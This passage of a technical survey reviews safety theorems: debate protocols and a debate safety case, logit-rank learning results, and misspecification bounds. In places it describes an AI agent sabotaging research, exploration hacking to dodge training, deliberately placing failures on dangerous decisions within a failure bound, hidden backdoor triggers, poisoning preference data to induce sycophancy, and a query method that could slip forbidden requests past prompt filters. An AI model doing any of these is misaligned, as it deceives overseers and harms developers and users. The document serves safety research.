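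Setting ρ = 10 would fix this, because the first stake would be only 0.01 and the estimator would lose 0.1 by lying. But the rewards shrink quickly in deeper debates. With six levels of splitting, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/128 if ρ is 2 and one ten-millionth if ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates of depth d to get a useful signal.

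### An honest prover needs stability, an honest estimator does not

The first theorem, called completeness, applies to an honest prover that can correctly answer every sub-claim it introduces and whose decomposition is ρ-stable at every level. With d levels, such a prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful.

The proof tracks the estimator's error down the tree. If the estimator is wrong by e about a claim, it must either contradict itself in the next round and be penalized, or be wrong by at least e/ρ about some sub-claim, which the honest prover then picks. The stake on that sub-claim is ρ times larger, so the estimator gains nothing by passing the error down, and the human judge exposes the error at the bottom of the tree.

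The second theorem, called soundness, limits a dishonest prover. For any prover there is an estimator that holds its average earnings to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator uses enough computation. This holds even when the prover's arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the sub-claims. The estimator only needs probabilities that this prover cannot tell from the truth. The proof starts from even odds and corrects the estimates each time the prover's behaviour reveals a systematic error. It shows that a limited number of corrections is enough.

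Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. Without it, an honest prover may lose a debate it should win, but a dishonest one gains no advantage. The protocol may also reject true answers whose only supporting arguments are unstable. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post about the paper (*Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025), praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An estimator that gives every long chain of claims a low probability defeats honest proofs as well as obfuscated arguments.

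The paper suggests requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and leaving debate for questions of evidence. Stability is more plausible for those questions because a good scientific review does not depend on any single study. A prover can also create stability by voting over many pieces of evidence for each claim, but safety then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol does not check. If each of ten pieces is wrong 10% of the time and at least six must hold, independent errors overturn the conclusion 0.16% of the time. If all ten come from the same faulty source, the figure is 10%.

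Another limitation is the amount of computation the estimator needs. Relative to the prover's, it grows like q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per level. For q = 10 this is about ten billion, before counting the factors for depth and accuracy. The analysis therefore treats q as a small constant. The construction also cannot be run, because each correction uses the true answers. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but training has to find it some other way.

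### The debate safety case

Another theorem covers training that comes close to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator plays its best response. Suppose that at most a share δ of questions lack a decomposition the prover can answer, and at most a share δ lack a stable one. If both players are within δ/ρ^(d+1) of their best possible earnings, the prover answers more than 1 − 5δ of all questions correctly. With δ = 1%, ρ = 2 and six levels (d = 6), the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly if both players are within 0.00008 of their best earnings. With ρ = 10, they must be within one billionth, so unstable arguments also make the equilibrium condition much harder to meet.

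Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on such a theorem. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, returns a paper, and is then reset. The case rests on four claims:

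- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
- At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The soundness theorem is not enough to support the second claim, because human judges may make systematic errors, and a prover might use a word in different senses in different sub-claims without the judge seeing both. The claim also requires stability, since training can only approximate the result of exploring the whole tree. Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence for stability yet and leave that box in their diagram blank.

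The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes one bad action per run on average. If sabotage requires ten bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in nine million. But the error rate is an average, so it also allows ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. The safety case therefore includes limiting what the agent can do and resetting it between runs to make coordination harder.

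### Why flat curves do not show convergence

To support the first claim, a developer can show that further training brings little improvement. Buhl and colleagues accept this as evidence of a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from small changes. The theorem needs a global equilibrium, where no other strategy would do much better. If something like the PL inequality held for both players, a small gradient would rule out large gains from switching strategies, but nobody has shown that such an inequality holds for debate.

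In a debate with ρ = 2 and six levels, if the estimator accepts everything the prover says, a prover that hides an untraceable flaw in a false argument gets a reward of 1/128, the same as an honest prover. The estimator could reduce that reward to zero, and increase its own by 1/128, by spreading its doubt over the sub-claims. But if it never tries this strategy, training cannot reinforce it, and both reward curves stay flat while the prover gives false answers.

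The example also limits a check that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose. They write that the prover's average reward shows whether training has succeeded, since a prover that often answers wrongly gets less reward. This is true only if the estimator is close to its best response, because the credulous estimator gives a dishonest prover full reward.

An estimator may miss a good strategy by accident, as in the sparse-reward experiments of Clay and colleagues. A capable model might also engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a strategy so that training does not reinforce it, for example by withholding certain good counterarguments. This would break the safety case at its first claim, because the theorem compares each player with the best available strategy, including those it has never tried. Buhl and colleagues regard exploration hacking as the main obstacle to reaching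 a global equilibrium, although they call this mostly a hunch.

They therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model is not missing large rewards, but say that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. One suggestion is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator probably had little left to gain. In the example above, this test works if the extra training makes the estimator try doubt, but an estimator that kept avoiding doubt would still pass. Another suggestion is to sample many responses from a trusted model and use the highest reward among them as a lower bound on what the debater should have found.

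### Singular learning theory as a test

Another proposal uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents it as a way to predict how models learn and generalise by relating training data to structures inside them. The theory measures how many parameter settings near a solution perform almost as well. If the loss is w², the settings with a loss below ε fill an interval whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), which is much larger when ε is small. The exponent is called the learning coefficient, λ, and a smaller λ means that more nearby settings perform almost as well.

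For an idealised learner that weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit n examples, the preferred solution has the lowest value of

n · (average loss) + λ · log n.

The learner can therefore start with a roomy but slightly worse solution and switch to a better one as it sees more examples. If the first solution's average loss is 0.02 higher and its λ is 100 lower, the switch comes at about 55,000 examples. Before then, the loss curve may look as though learning has finished. Gradient descent is not this idealised process, so the formula is only a guide to what real networks do.

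The test Buhl and colleagues have in mind uses a related quantity, the susceptibility, which measures how strongly a model's behaviour would respond to a slight change in its training data. Researchers can estimate it without retraining by sampling many parameter settings close to the trained ones and computing how the behaviour varies together with the loss on the data that would be added. If a little more data of some kind would raise a debater's reward sharply, the debater has not learned to get all the reward available, which may be a sign of exploration hacking.

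Because the samples stay close to the trained parameters, the test may miss a strategy that the model almost never uses. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, the average reward would hardly change even with data that demonstrated the better action. Measuring the logarithm of that action's probability avoids this problem, but only if the researchers already know which strategy to look for.

*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats the effect of training dynamics on generalisation as an open problem. It warns that a model can achieve low training loss and still act unsafely in another setting. Published tests that use singular learning theory to check convergence in debate training are hard to find.

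### Experiments with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first complete attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The prover and estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned from the judge's answers after every batch. The prover learned by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch, so a run of 100 batches updated it only about 20 times.

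Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point was almost flat, which here meant that the prover had hardly changed, not that training had settled. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that gradient training can find the equilibrium. They consider the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the models were small, the debates were shallow, the judge's labels were noisy, and the prover received few updates. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

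On stability, they checked only whether each sub-claim was related to the claim it was meant to support, and often it was not. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first sub-claim did not represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. One cannot yet measure the stability of an argument like this, because it does not decompose the main claim.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports more encouraging results for debate in general. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, a weaker model judged a stronger model's work better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case, but only when the judge was capable enough. These results leave open whether the arguments are stable or whether training reaches an equilibrium.

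Direct measurements of stability are hard to find for real arguments, although calculating it for a single argument is simple. An argument with ten sub-claims has 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If researchers know the correct answers and which combinations support the conclusion, a standard optimisation program can compute ρ exactly. The difficult part is getting the correct answers for questions hard enough to need debate.

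## Low logit rank: an assumption taken from measurements of language models

Researchers measured low logit rank in language models before they assumed it in a proof. Most of the conditions so far were introduced because a proof needed them, and were measured later, if at all. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reported the pattern in the outputs of several models, and six weeks later the same researchers published a learning theorem that assumes it. The pattern concerns how a model's responses to different prompts relate to one another, so researchers can look for it without knowing the network's parameters.

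### A matrix of prompts and continuations

One can make a table from a language model's log-probabilities, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others.

Suppose a model chooses among three words. Each entry below is the logarithm of a word's probability minus the average of these logarithms across its row.

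| Prompt | "good" | "fine" | "bad" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film won every prize. It was | 2 | 0 | −2 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| Many people liked the film. It was | 1 | 0 | −1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Few people liked the film. It was | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |

Every row is a multiple of the second, so the three-by-three matrix has rank one. To predict the word after the first prompt, one can give the model the second prompt instead, double the three entries and apply the softmax. The probabilities in the last column form a matrix of rank three, so the rank is low only on the logarithmic scale. The same contrast appears in real models, because the likely continuations of two unrelated prompts hardly overlap.

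The matrix has a row for each prompt h and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. Each entry is the centred log-probability of z after h followed by f. If the columns cover all continuations up to some length, a prompt's row contains everything needed to generate a response of that length. A model has logit rank d if no such matrix has rank above d, and approximate logit rank d if each such matrix is close to one of rank d.

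For a single next token, the matrix always has low rank, because the network computes all its log-probabilities from one vector that is much shorter than the vocabulary. The vector's length does not limit the rank once longer continuations are included. Suppose the entries for "good", "fine" and "bad" are always a multiple of (1, 0, −1), and the multiplier depends on both the prompt and the continuation. The single-token matrix then has rank one, but if the multipliers follow no pattern, the rank of the full matrix can be as high as the number of prompts.

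### How fast the singular values fall

Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion, and Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. For the main experiments, they took about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia passages. The prompts and continuations came from different passages, so most combinations are not natural text. They kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation, which gives about five billion entries per model.

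A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are their sizes. The sum of the first r of these matrices is the best rank-r approximation to the original. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

The team fitted the rule σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−α) to the singular values, leaving out the largest. The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, slightly above ½ for most of the other trained models, and 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training. Under this rule, the squared singular values of an infinite matrix have a finite sum only if α is greater than ½. The table shows the rank needed to account for half of that sum if the rule holds exactly.

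| Prompts in the matrix | α = 0.536 (OLMo-7b) | α = 0.374 (untrained OLMo-1b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 | 880 |
| 100 million | 370 | 6.6 million |
| 1 trillion | 1,500 | 64 billion |
| Unlimited | 8,600 | no finite rank |

For the trained model, a fixed rank is enough at any matrix size, but that rank can be very large. Accounting for 90% of the sum instead of half would take a rank of about 44 trillion if the matrix size were unlimited. The fitted exponent is also only slightly above ½, and Golowich and colleagues note that it tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. If it eventually reached ½, no fixed rank would be enough for every matrix size.

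The team also measured the error as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of the low-rank approximation. As the rank rose from 5 to 500, this error fell along a similar power law in the full matrix and in parts of it with as few as a sixteenth of its entries.

Several controls suggest that the low-rank pattern comes from training. A matrix of independent random numbers has nearly equal singular values. In OLMo-1b, the low-rank error dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value. Results were similar with 200 tokens per continuation, or with 50 randomly chosen tokens.

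In another control, the team shuffled all the tokens among the continuations, which made the continuations nonsense. If one prompt's row was roughly a combination of other rows before the shuffle, much the same combination usually still approximated it afterwards. These relations between prompts also carried over substantially from one trained model to another.

### Responding to one prompt by querying others

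If these relations hold even for nonsense, it should be possible to generate a response to a prompt without giving the model that prompt. Golowich and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1b with a procedure called LinGen. They took 40,000 other prompts and used regression to find weights that make the weighted sum of those prompts' rows approximate the target prompt's row. LinGen then writes a response one token at a time. It appends the text written so far to each of the 40,000 prompts, gets the model's log-probabilities for the next token, takes their weighted sum with the same fixed weights, applies the softmax and samples a token.

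The test used 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, with five 15-token responses to each, and compared LinGen's next-token distributions with those the model produces when given the target prompt. LinGen came closer than OLMo-1b restricted to the last five tokens of context, an earlier version of OLMo-1b from the end of its first training stage, and a version of LinGen whose weights came from single-token predictions alone. This last version did well on the first token but soon got worse, which supports using longer continuations.

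In a harder test, the team shuffled the tokens among the 40,000 prompts, and likewise among the continuations used to fit the weights. LinGen did worse but still beat every baseline. One target prompt described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma. Using only nonsense prompts, LinGen continued it with "The station is a 24/7 transmitter reports that broadcasts to Tulsa". The grammar is poor, but the continuation stays on topic and names a city in Oklahoma.

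The model did receive the target prompt at an earlier stage, because the regression needs that prompt's row, and obtaining the row took about 10,000 queries. Golowich and colleagues expect that a second, perhaps weaker, model could supply the weights instead, but they haven't tested this. If it works, an attacker could get a response to a forbidden request even though a filter on incoming prompts would receive only scrambled text. The attack would be slow, at 40,000 queries per token, and the team leaves open whether it works against real safeguards.

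### Why a learner needs queries

A model of exact logit rank d is equivalent to a simple recurrent network with a state of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and a softmax of a linear function of the state gives the probabilities of the next token. Learning such a model from examples of its text is hard even at rank 2.

Consider a model that writes 100 random bits and then a final one. The final bit shows whether the number of ones at a fixed, secret list of positions is odd, except that the model flips it 10% of the time. Cryptographers call this a noisy parity. Predicting what follows a prompt requires knowing only whether the prompt has an odd or even number of ones at the secret positions. The matrix therefore has at most two distinct rows for prompts of a given length, so its rank is at most 2.

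A learner that only reads samples has to find the secret list among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities. Without the random flips, it could find the list by solving a system of linear equations, but the flips make this method fail. No efficient algorithm is known, and some cryptography assumes that none exists. A learner that can choose its own prompts needs only 100 queries, one for each position. In each query, it submits 100 bits with a 1 in that position and 0s elsewhere, and asks for the probabilities of the final bit. If 1 is more probable than 0, the position is on the list.

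### The learning theorem

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) let the learner submit any text and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. Many commercial interfaces support such queries. If an interface returns only sampled tokens, the learner can estimate the log-probabilities by sampling repeatedly, which is practical if the interface also allows a high temperature.

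For each position in the text, the algorithm keeps a set of basis prompts and a set of test continuations. It samples new texts from the model and tries to express their rows as combinations of the basis rows, with no weight larger than 2. It then checks whether these combinations predict the log-probabilities on continuations outside the test set. If a combination fails on a continuation, the algorithm adds that continuation to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the test set had missed, and there are only d independent directions, so the number of failures per position is at most about d, apart from logarithmic factors. When the checks pass, the stored data are enough to generate text without further access to the model.

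The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a copy whose total variation distance from the original is at most ε. This means that the two models' probabilities for any set of texts differ by at most ε. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the proof's count of queries grows like

T¹³ · d⁴ · V / ε⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors. (The theorem as printed has V⁴.) The cost is polynomial, which is what theorists mean by efficient, but with T = 100, d = 500, V = 100,000 and ε = 0.1 it is about 6 × 10⁴⁵ queries.

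Real models have low rank only approximately, so the theorem allows an error ε_avg, the average difference between the model's centred log-probabilities and the entries of a rank-d matrix. The average is over prompts and continuations taken from separate texts generated by the model, each ending in a random token. Bounding the average error is enough because the algorithm only submits text of this kind, joining the beginning of one sampled text to a piece of another. Earlier algorithms for a related problem could submit extremely unlikely texts, where the error may be large even if the average is small. The team then estimated ε_avg, the quantity the proof uses, on a real model, as Tran and colleagues recommend.

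The measured error is far too large for the theorem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the accuracy of the copy satisfies

ε⁹ ≈ T³¹ · d^9.5 · V⁴ · ε_avg.

A distance of 1 guarantees nothing, so even without the factors for T and V, ε_avg has to be below d^(−9.5). For d = 500 that is about 10⁻²⁶, and with T = 100 and V = 100,000 it is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸. On OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens, the error fell only as d^(−0.1). Raising the rank therefore widens the gap between the measured error and the error that the theorem allows. From rank 5 to rank 500, the measured error fell by about 37%, while the allowed error shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁹.

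Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d. Some dependence on text length and vocabulary size is unavoidable. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. The resulting model of rank 4,000 wrote readable sentences, such as "Once upon a time, there was a big house, where a family lived in", even though the experiment fell outside the conditions of the proof.

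### Accurate copies and rare prompts

The theorem is about copying a model, and an accurate copy of a harmful model is also harmful. Even a copy of a safe model may be less safe than the original. If the original writes something dangerous in one in a million texts, a copy at a distance of 0.01 may do so in one in a hundred. The distance is also measured over whole texts that the model writes without a user. If only one in 1,000 of these texts begins with a certain request, the copy can answer that request completely differently and still be within 0.01. A practical version of the theorem would also threaten developers who want to keep a model's abilities private, because anyone with access to the log-probabilities could reproduce the model.

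The measurements can also miss how a model behaves on rare prompts. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of containing it. If the trigger shifted every log-probability by 10, it would add only 0.00001 to the average error. A model can therefore have low measured rank and still contain a backdoor, and attackers look for such unusual prompts. Even for models of exact low rank, the October paper's theorem covers only the more common sequences, because some of the rank may come from sequences so rare that no efficient algorithm would find them.

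### Evidence from other models and possible safety uses

Independent replications of the rank measurements are hard to find, as are tests on models as large as those companies now deploy. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) studied the single-token case in natural text. A matrix of rank 2,560 approximated the observed next-token frequencies well, but it is unknown whether this would hold for a larger sample. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found a related regularity in 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, where the effects of small prompt changes roughly add up on the logarithmic scale.

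The two papers by Golowich and colleagues don't describe any of their models as preference-trained, so the measurements are limited evidence about RLHF and DPO. The closed form behind both methods adds r(x,y)/β and a constant for each prompt to the log-probability of each response. If the matrix of rewards has low rank, this can raise the rank of the response log-probabilities only a little, but a reward that depends on the combination of prompt and response in complicated ways could raise it a lot. Measuring the same model before and after preference training would show how much the training changes its rank.

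Researchers have already used the logarithmic scale to study preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, a method that Aden-Ali, Golowich and others introduced the same year. The method takes an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic", measures how much it raises the log-probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. These pairs look unrelated to the instruction, so a person checking the data for tampering could easily miss the problem. Yet a model trained on them with DPO becomes more sycophantic, even if a different model did the selecting. The paper also offers a defence called SALVE, which searches for a prompt that would explain the selected data. The prompts it recovered reflected the hidden trait.

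## What a guarantee is worth when its assumptions fail

A safety theorem bounds the probability of failure only if its assumptions hold. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a system exceeds its limits with probability at most δ, where δ is one in a million, and a reviewer is 80% confident in the assumptions. The theorem then supports a confidence of 0.8 × 0.999999, or 79.99992%, that the system stays within its limits. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises that confidence by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

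### The arithmetic of confidence

The remaining 20% is not a 20% chance of disaster, because a system can be safe for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for estimates of catastrophic risk that covers both cases. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|¬A) · P(¬A).

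When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

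The table applies the formula to a trained system, assuming its risk of failure is 10% if the theorem's assumptions are false.

| δ | Confidence in the assumptions | Total risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 2.8% |
| One in a million | 80% | 2.00008% |
| One in a billion | 80% | 2.00000008% |
| One in a million | 99% | 0.1001% |

Ord and colleagues argue that when P(X|A) is extremely low, doubt about the argument raises rather than lowers the overall estimate, because practically any value of P(X|¬A) is higher.

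Confidence falls quickly when a theorem needs several conditions. If it rests on nine independent assumptions, each 97.5% likely to be true, the probability that all nine are true is only 80%. Checking the proof more carefully helps little. Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, an adequate model of the case and correct calculations. In a safety theorem, the proof is the calculation and the regularity assumptions are part of the model. Having software check every line of the proof might raise confidence in the calculation from 99% to nearly 100%. But if confidence in the model is 80%, confidence in both together rises only from 79% to 80%.

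A second safety argument can help. If two arguments are each 80% likely to be sound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 4%. But safety theorems often share assumptions. If 15 of the 20 percentage points of doubt about each argument come from a shared assumption, that chance rises to about 15%.

Some assumptions are almost certainly false if taken literally. For example, no one expects the value of every action to be an exact weighted sum of a fixed list of features. For such assumptions, the useful question is how much the guarantee weakens when they are slightly wrong.

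### How small errors grow

In ordinary prediction, a false assumption adds a prediction error about as large as the error in the assumption. Suppose d features describe each action, and some weighted sum of them gives every action's reward to within ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz note that a linear fit to n examples then has an average squared error of order d/n + ε² on new examples from the same source (*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, 2019). With enough data, the typical error is about ε.

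The error can be much larger for an action that the learner picks because its estimated reward is high. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the learner tests 1,000 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each tested action has a reward of 0.001, and all other actions have a reward of 0. A linear model with zero weights is right to within 0.001, but fitting the tested actions gives every feature a weight of 0.001. An untested action with every feature equal to 0.032 (one divided by √1,000) then has an estimated reward of 0.032, although its true reward is 0. This error is √d times the zero-weight model's maximum error of 0.001, where d is the number of features.

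Lattimore and colleagues prove that a learner can keep the damage to roughly this size by choosing its tests well. Without noise, it can find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best by trying at most 4d · log log d + 16 actions. Reaching an accuracy close to ε can take an extremely large number of trials. For some sets of features, reaching accuracy a takes at least ½ · exp((d−1)ε²/(8a²)) trials on average. The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.001 and d = 1,000.

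| Accuracy demanded | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | At least 18 trillion, for some features |
| 0.003 | At least 530,000, for some features |
| 0.092 | At most about 7,750, for any features |

Tasks with many steps magnify the error further. Lattimore and colleagues consider a learner that can start its simulator from any state, and they assume that the values of all policies are within ε of linear. The learner's final policy falls short of the best by at most a constant times ε√d/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because errors accumulate over rounds of policy improvement, and the other because a policy that acts on wrong values can lose something at every step. The next table leaves out constants and assumes ample data, with ε = 0.001, d = 1,000 and γ = 0.99.

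| Task | Growth of the error | Size | Largest possible reward or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rewards of typical actions | ε | 0.001 | 1 |
| Choose one good action | ε√d | 0.032 | 1 |
| Choose a policy for many steps | ε√d/(1−γ)² | 316 | 100 |

The last guarantee is vacuous. The linear model would have to be accurate to about 0.000003 to bring the bound down to 1. Lattimore and colleagues believe nobody can improve the factor of 1/(1−γ)².

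More experience does not remove this kind of error. When a learner chooses actions over T rounds, its total loss includes a term of order ε√d · T, so the average loss per round stays above zero. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a lower bound showing that some loss proportional to εT is unavoidable in this setting. The paper studies a milder violation, where the model's error shrinks for actions close to the best and the average loss can go to zero.

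A learner that relies heavily on an assumption may also collect too little data to detect that the assumption is false. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows that any algorithm whose total loss on exactly linear problems grows only like d√T, the optimal rate, has a loss proportional to T on some problem where a single action departs from the linear model. The proof uses an action that looks poor under the linear model, so the algorithm tries it only a few times, even if it is actually the best one.

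How much a violation matters depends on its size relative to the differences between actions. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that learning becomes inefficient once the model's error exceeds about Δ/√d, where Δ is the gap in expected reward between the best action and the next best, and d is the number of features. With Δ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.003, ignoring logarithmic factors.

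### A threshold in the amount of data

In other problems, increasing the error has little effect until it crosses a threshold, and then the amount of data needed grows enormously. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) constructs an environment shaped like a binary tree with H levels, where the agent goes left or right at each level. One of the 2^(H−1) endpoints has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0.

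Each state's features are a random vector of length about 1, and in enough dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the linear model's weights equal the winning end point's feature vector, its estimate is about 1 there and within δ of 0 at the other end points, where δ in this result is the model's error. An accurate linear model therefore exists, but the agent can't tell from the features where the reward is, so it has to try end points one by one.

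Du and colleagues prove that finding a policy within ½ of the best, with probability 0.9, takes at least on the order of min(number of states, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)) attempts, where H is the number of levels in the tree, d the number of features and δ the approximation error. With 50 levels and 4,096 features, and ignoring the constant factor, this lower bound is 13 attempts for an error of 0.1, 28,000 for 0.2 and ten billion for 0.3. The bound holds even if the linear features approximate the values of every policy and the agent knows the layout of the tree.

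A polynomial number of attempts would be enough in this environment if the best policy's values were exactly linear, because the transitions are deterministic. So a theorem that assumes exact linearity can be correct without indicating how much data a nearly linear problem needs. For example, the RLHF theorem of Li and colleagues assumes an exactly linear reward, so it gives no bound for a reward that departs from linearity by even 0.001.

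### Sufficient conditions and lower bounds

Most assumptions in safety proofs are sufficient conditions, so their failure doesn't show that the guaranteed result is false. For example, language models train well even though measurements along their training runs are hard to reconcile with a useful PL inequality.

A lower bound gives more information because it identifies problems on which every algorithm fails when only some weaker condition holds. Any general theorem therefore has to add something to that condition, and there may be several possible additions. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhry and Ren, 2021) reviews what has to be assumed alongside linearity, based on a lecture by Sham Kakade. The table combines its results with those of Du and colleagues. "Linear" refers to the values of the best policy, and the last column shows whether a number of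 samples polynomial in d and H is always enough.

| What holds | Enough? |
|---|---|
| Exactly linear values | No |
| Exactly linear values, deterministic environment | Yes |
| Exactly linear values, best action clearly better in every state | No |
| The same, plus a simulator that can start from any state | Yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | Yes |
| Values linear up to an error of about √(H/d), deterministic environment | No |

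In 2019, Du and colleagues listed the first row as an open problem. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári then proved that the number of samples needed can grow like the smaller of 2^d and 2^H, which is about 10¹⁵ when both are 50. Linearity alone is therefore not enough. Adding a deterministic environment, a simulator with a clear best action, or completeness can be enough, so no single addition in the table is necessary.

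These lower bounds, like those for logged data, concern only the hardest problems in a family. Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, since almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. This argument is only partly convincing, because features from a trained network are not random and many tasks give some reward along the way.

Chaudhry and Ren describe an experiment that tests this concern using learned features. Researchers took features from a network trained to evaluate a policy for a simulated walking robot, so that policy's values should have been approximately linear in them. They then used fitted Q-iteration to evaluate the same policy from logged data. Accuracy was good when all the data came from that policy, but it fell substantially when they added data from random behaviour, even when half the data still came from the policy. The result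 supports the theoretical concern about a mismatch between the data and the policy, but it doesn't show that the error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### When optimisation or the system selects the failures

Optimisation can select the cases where an assumption fails, as it does in reward hacking. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 candidate policies have accurate reward estimates and the other ten have estimates inflated above all the rest. A policy picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of the ten, but an optimiser that picks the highest estimate will choose one of them.

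Average performance can also hide rare failures without any such selection. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. People differ slightly in where they drive on a wide road, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting these differences better. A second model that predicts them less well but avoids rare obstacles more reliably can have a worse average loss, even though it is far safer.

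The Aligned-PAC framework replaces a single score with many separate requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and acceptable limit, so driving better on ordinary roads can't make up for failing to avoid obstacles. To test whether a finished model meets requirements it was not trained on, an evaluator draws new requirements at random and measures the squared amount by which the model exceeds each limit. With losses between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the theorem needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate the difference between training and new requirements to within 0.1, with 95% confidence.

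This result needs no assumption about smoothness, realizability or the size of the network. It does assume that the new requirements are sampled independently from a distribution that represents what people want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing such requirements is an open problem. An error of 0.1 is also large, since it could include complete failure on one requirement in ten. For an error of 0.01, the evaluator would need about 350,000 requirements.

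The problem is worse if a capable system can influence which cases fail. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that guarantees from learning theory usually cover only a share 1 − ε of cases and treat the failures as random. Suppose a system makes a million decisions with an allowed failure rate of 0.1%, and 100 of them could cause a disaster. If failures are random, there is about a 90% chance that none of those 100 fails. But a system that deliberately fails on all 100 has a failure rate of only 0.01%, well within the guarantee. To rule out even one deliberate failure, ε would have to be below one in a million.

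UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome. If each of 11 answers is wrong 0.1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about five times in 10¹⁶. Averaging gives no protection if the system chooses the same dangerous question every time.

### Guarantees from explicit assumptions

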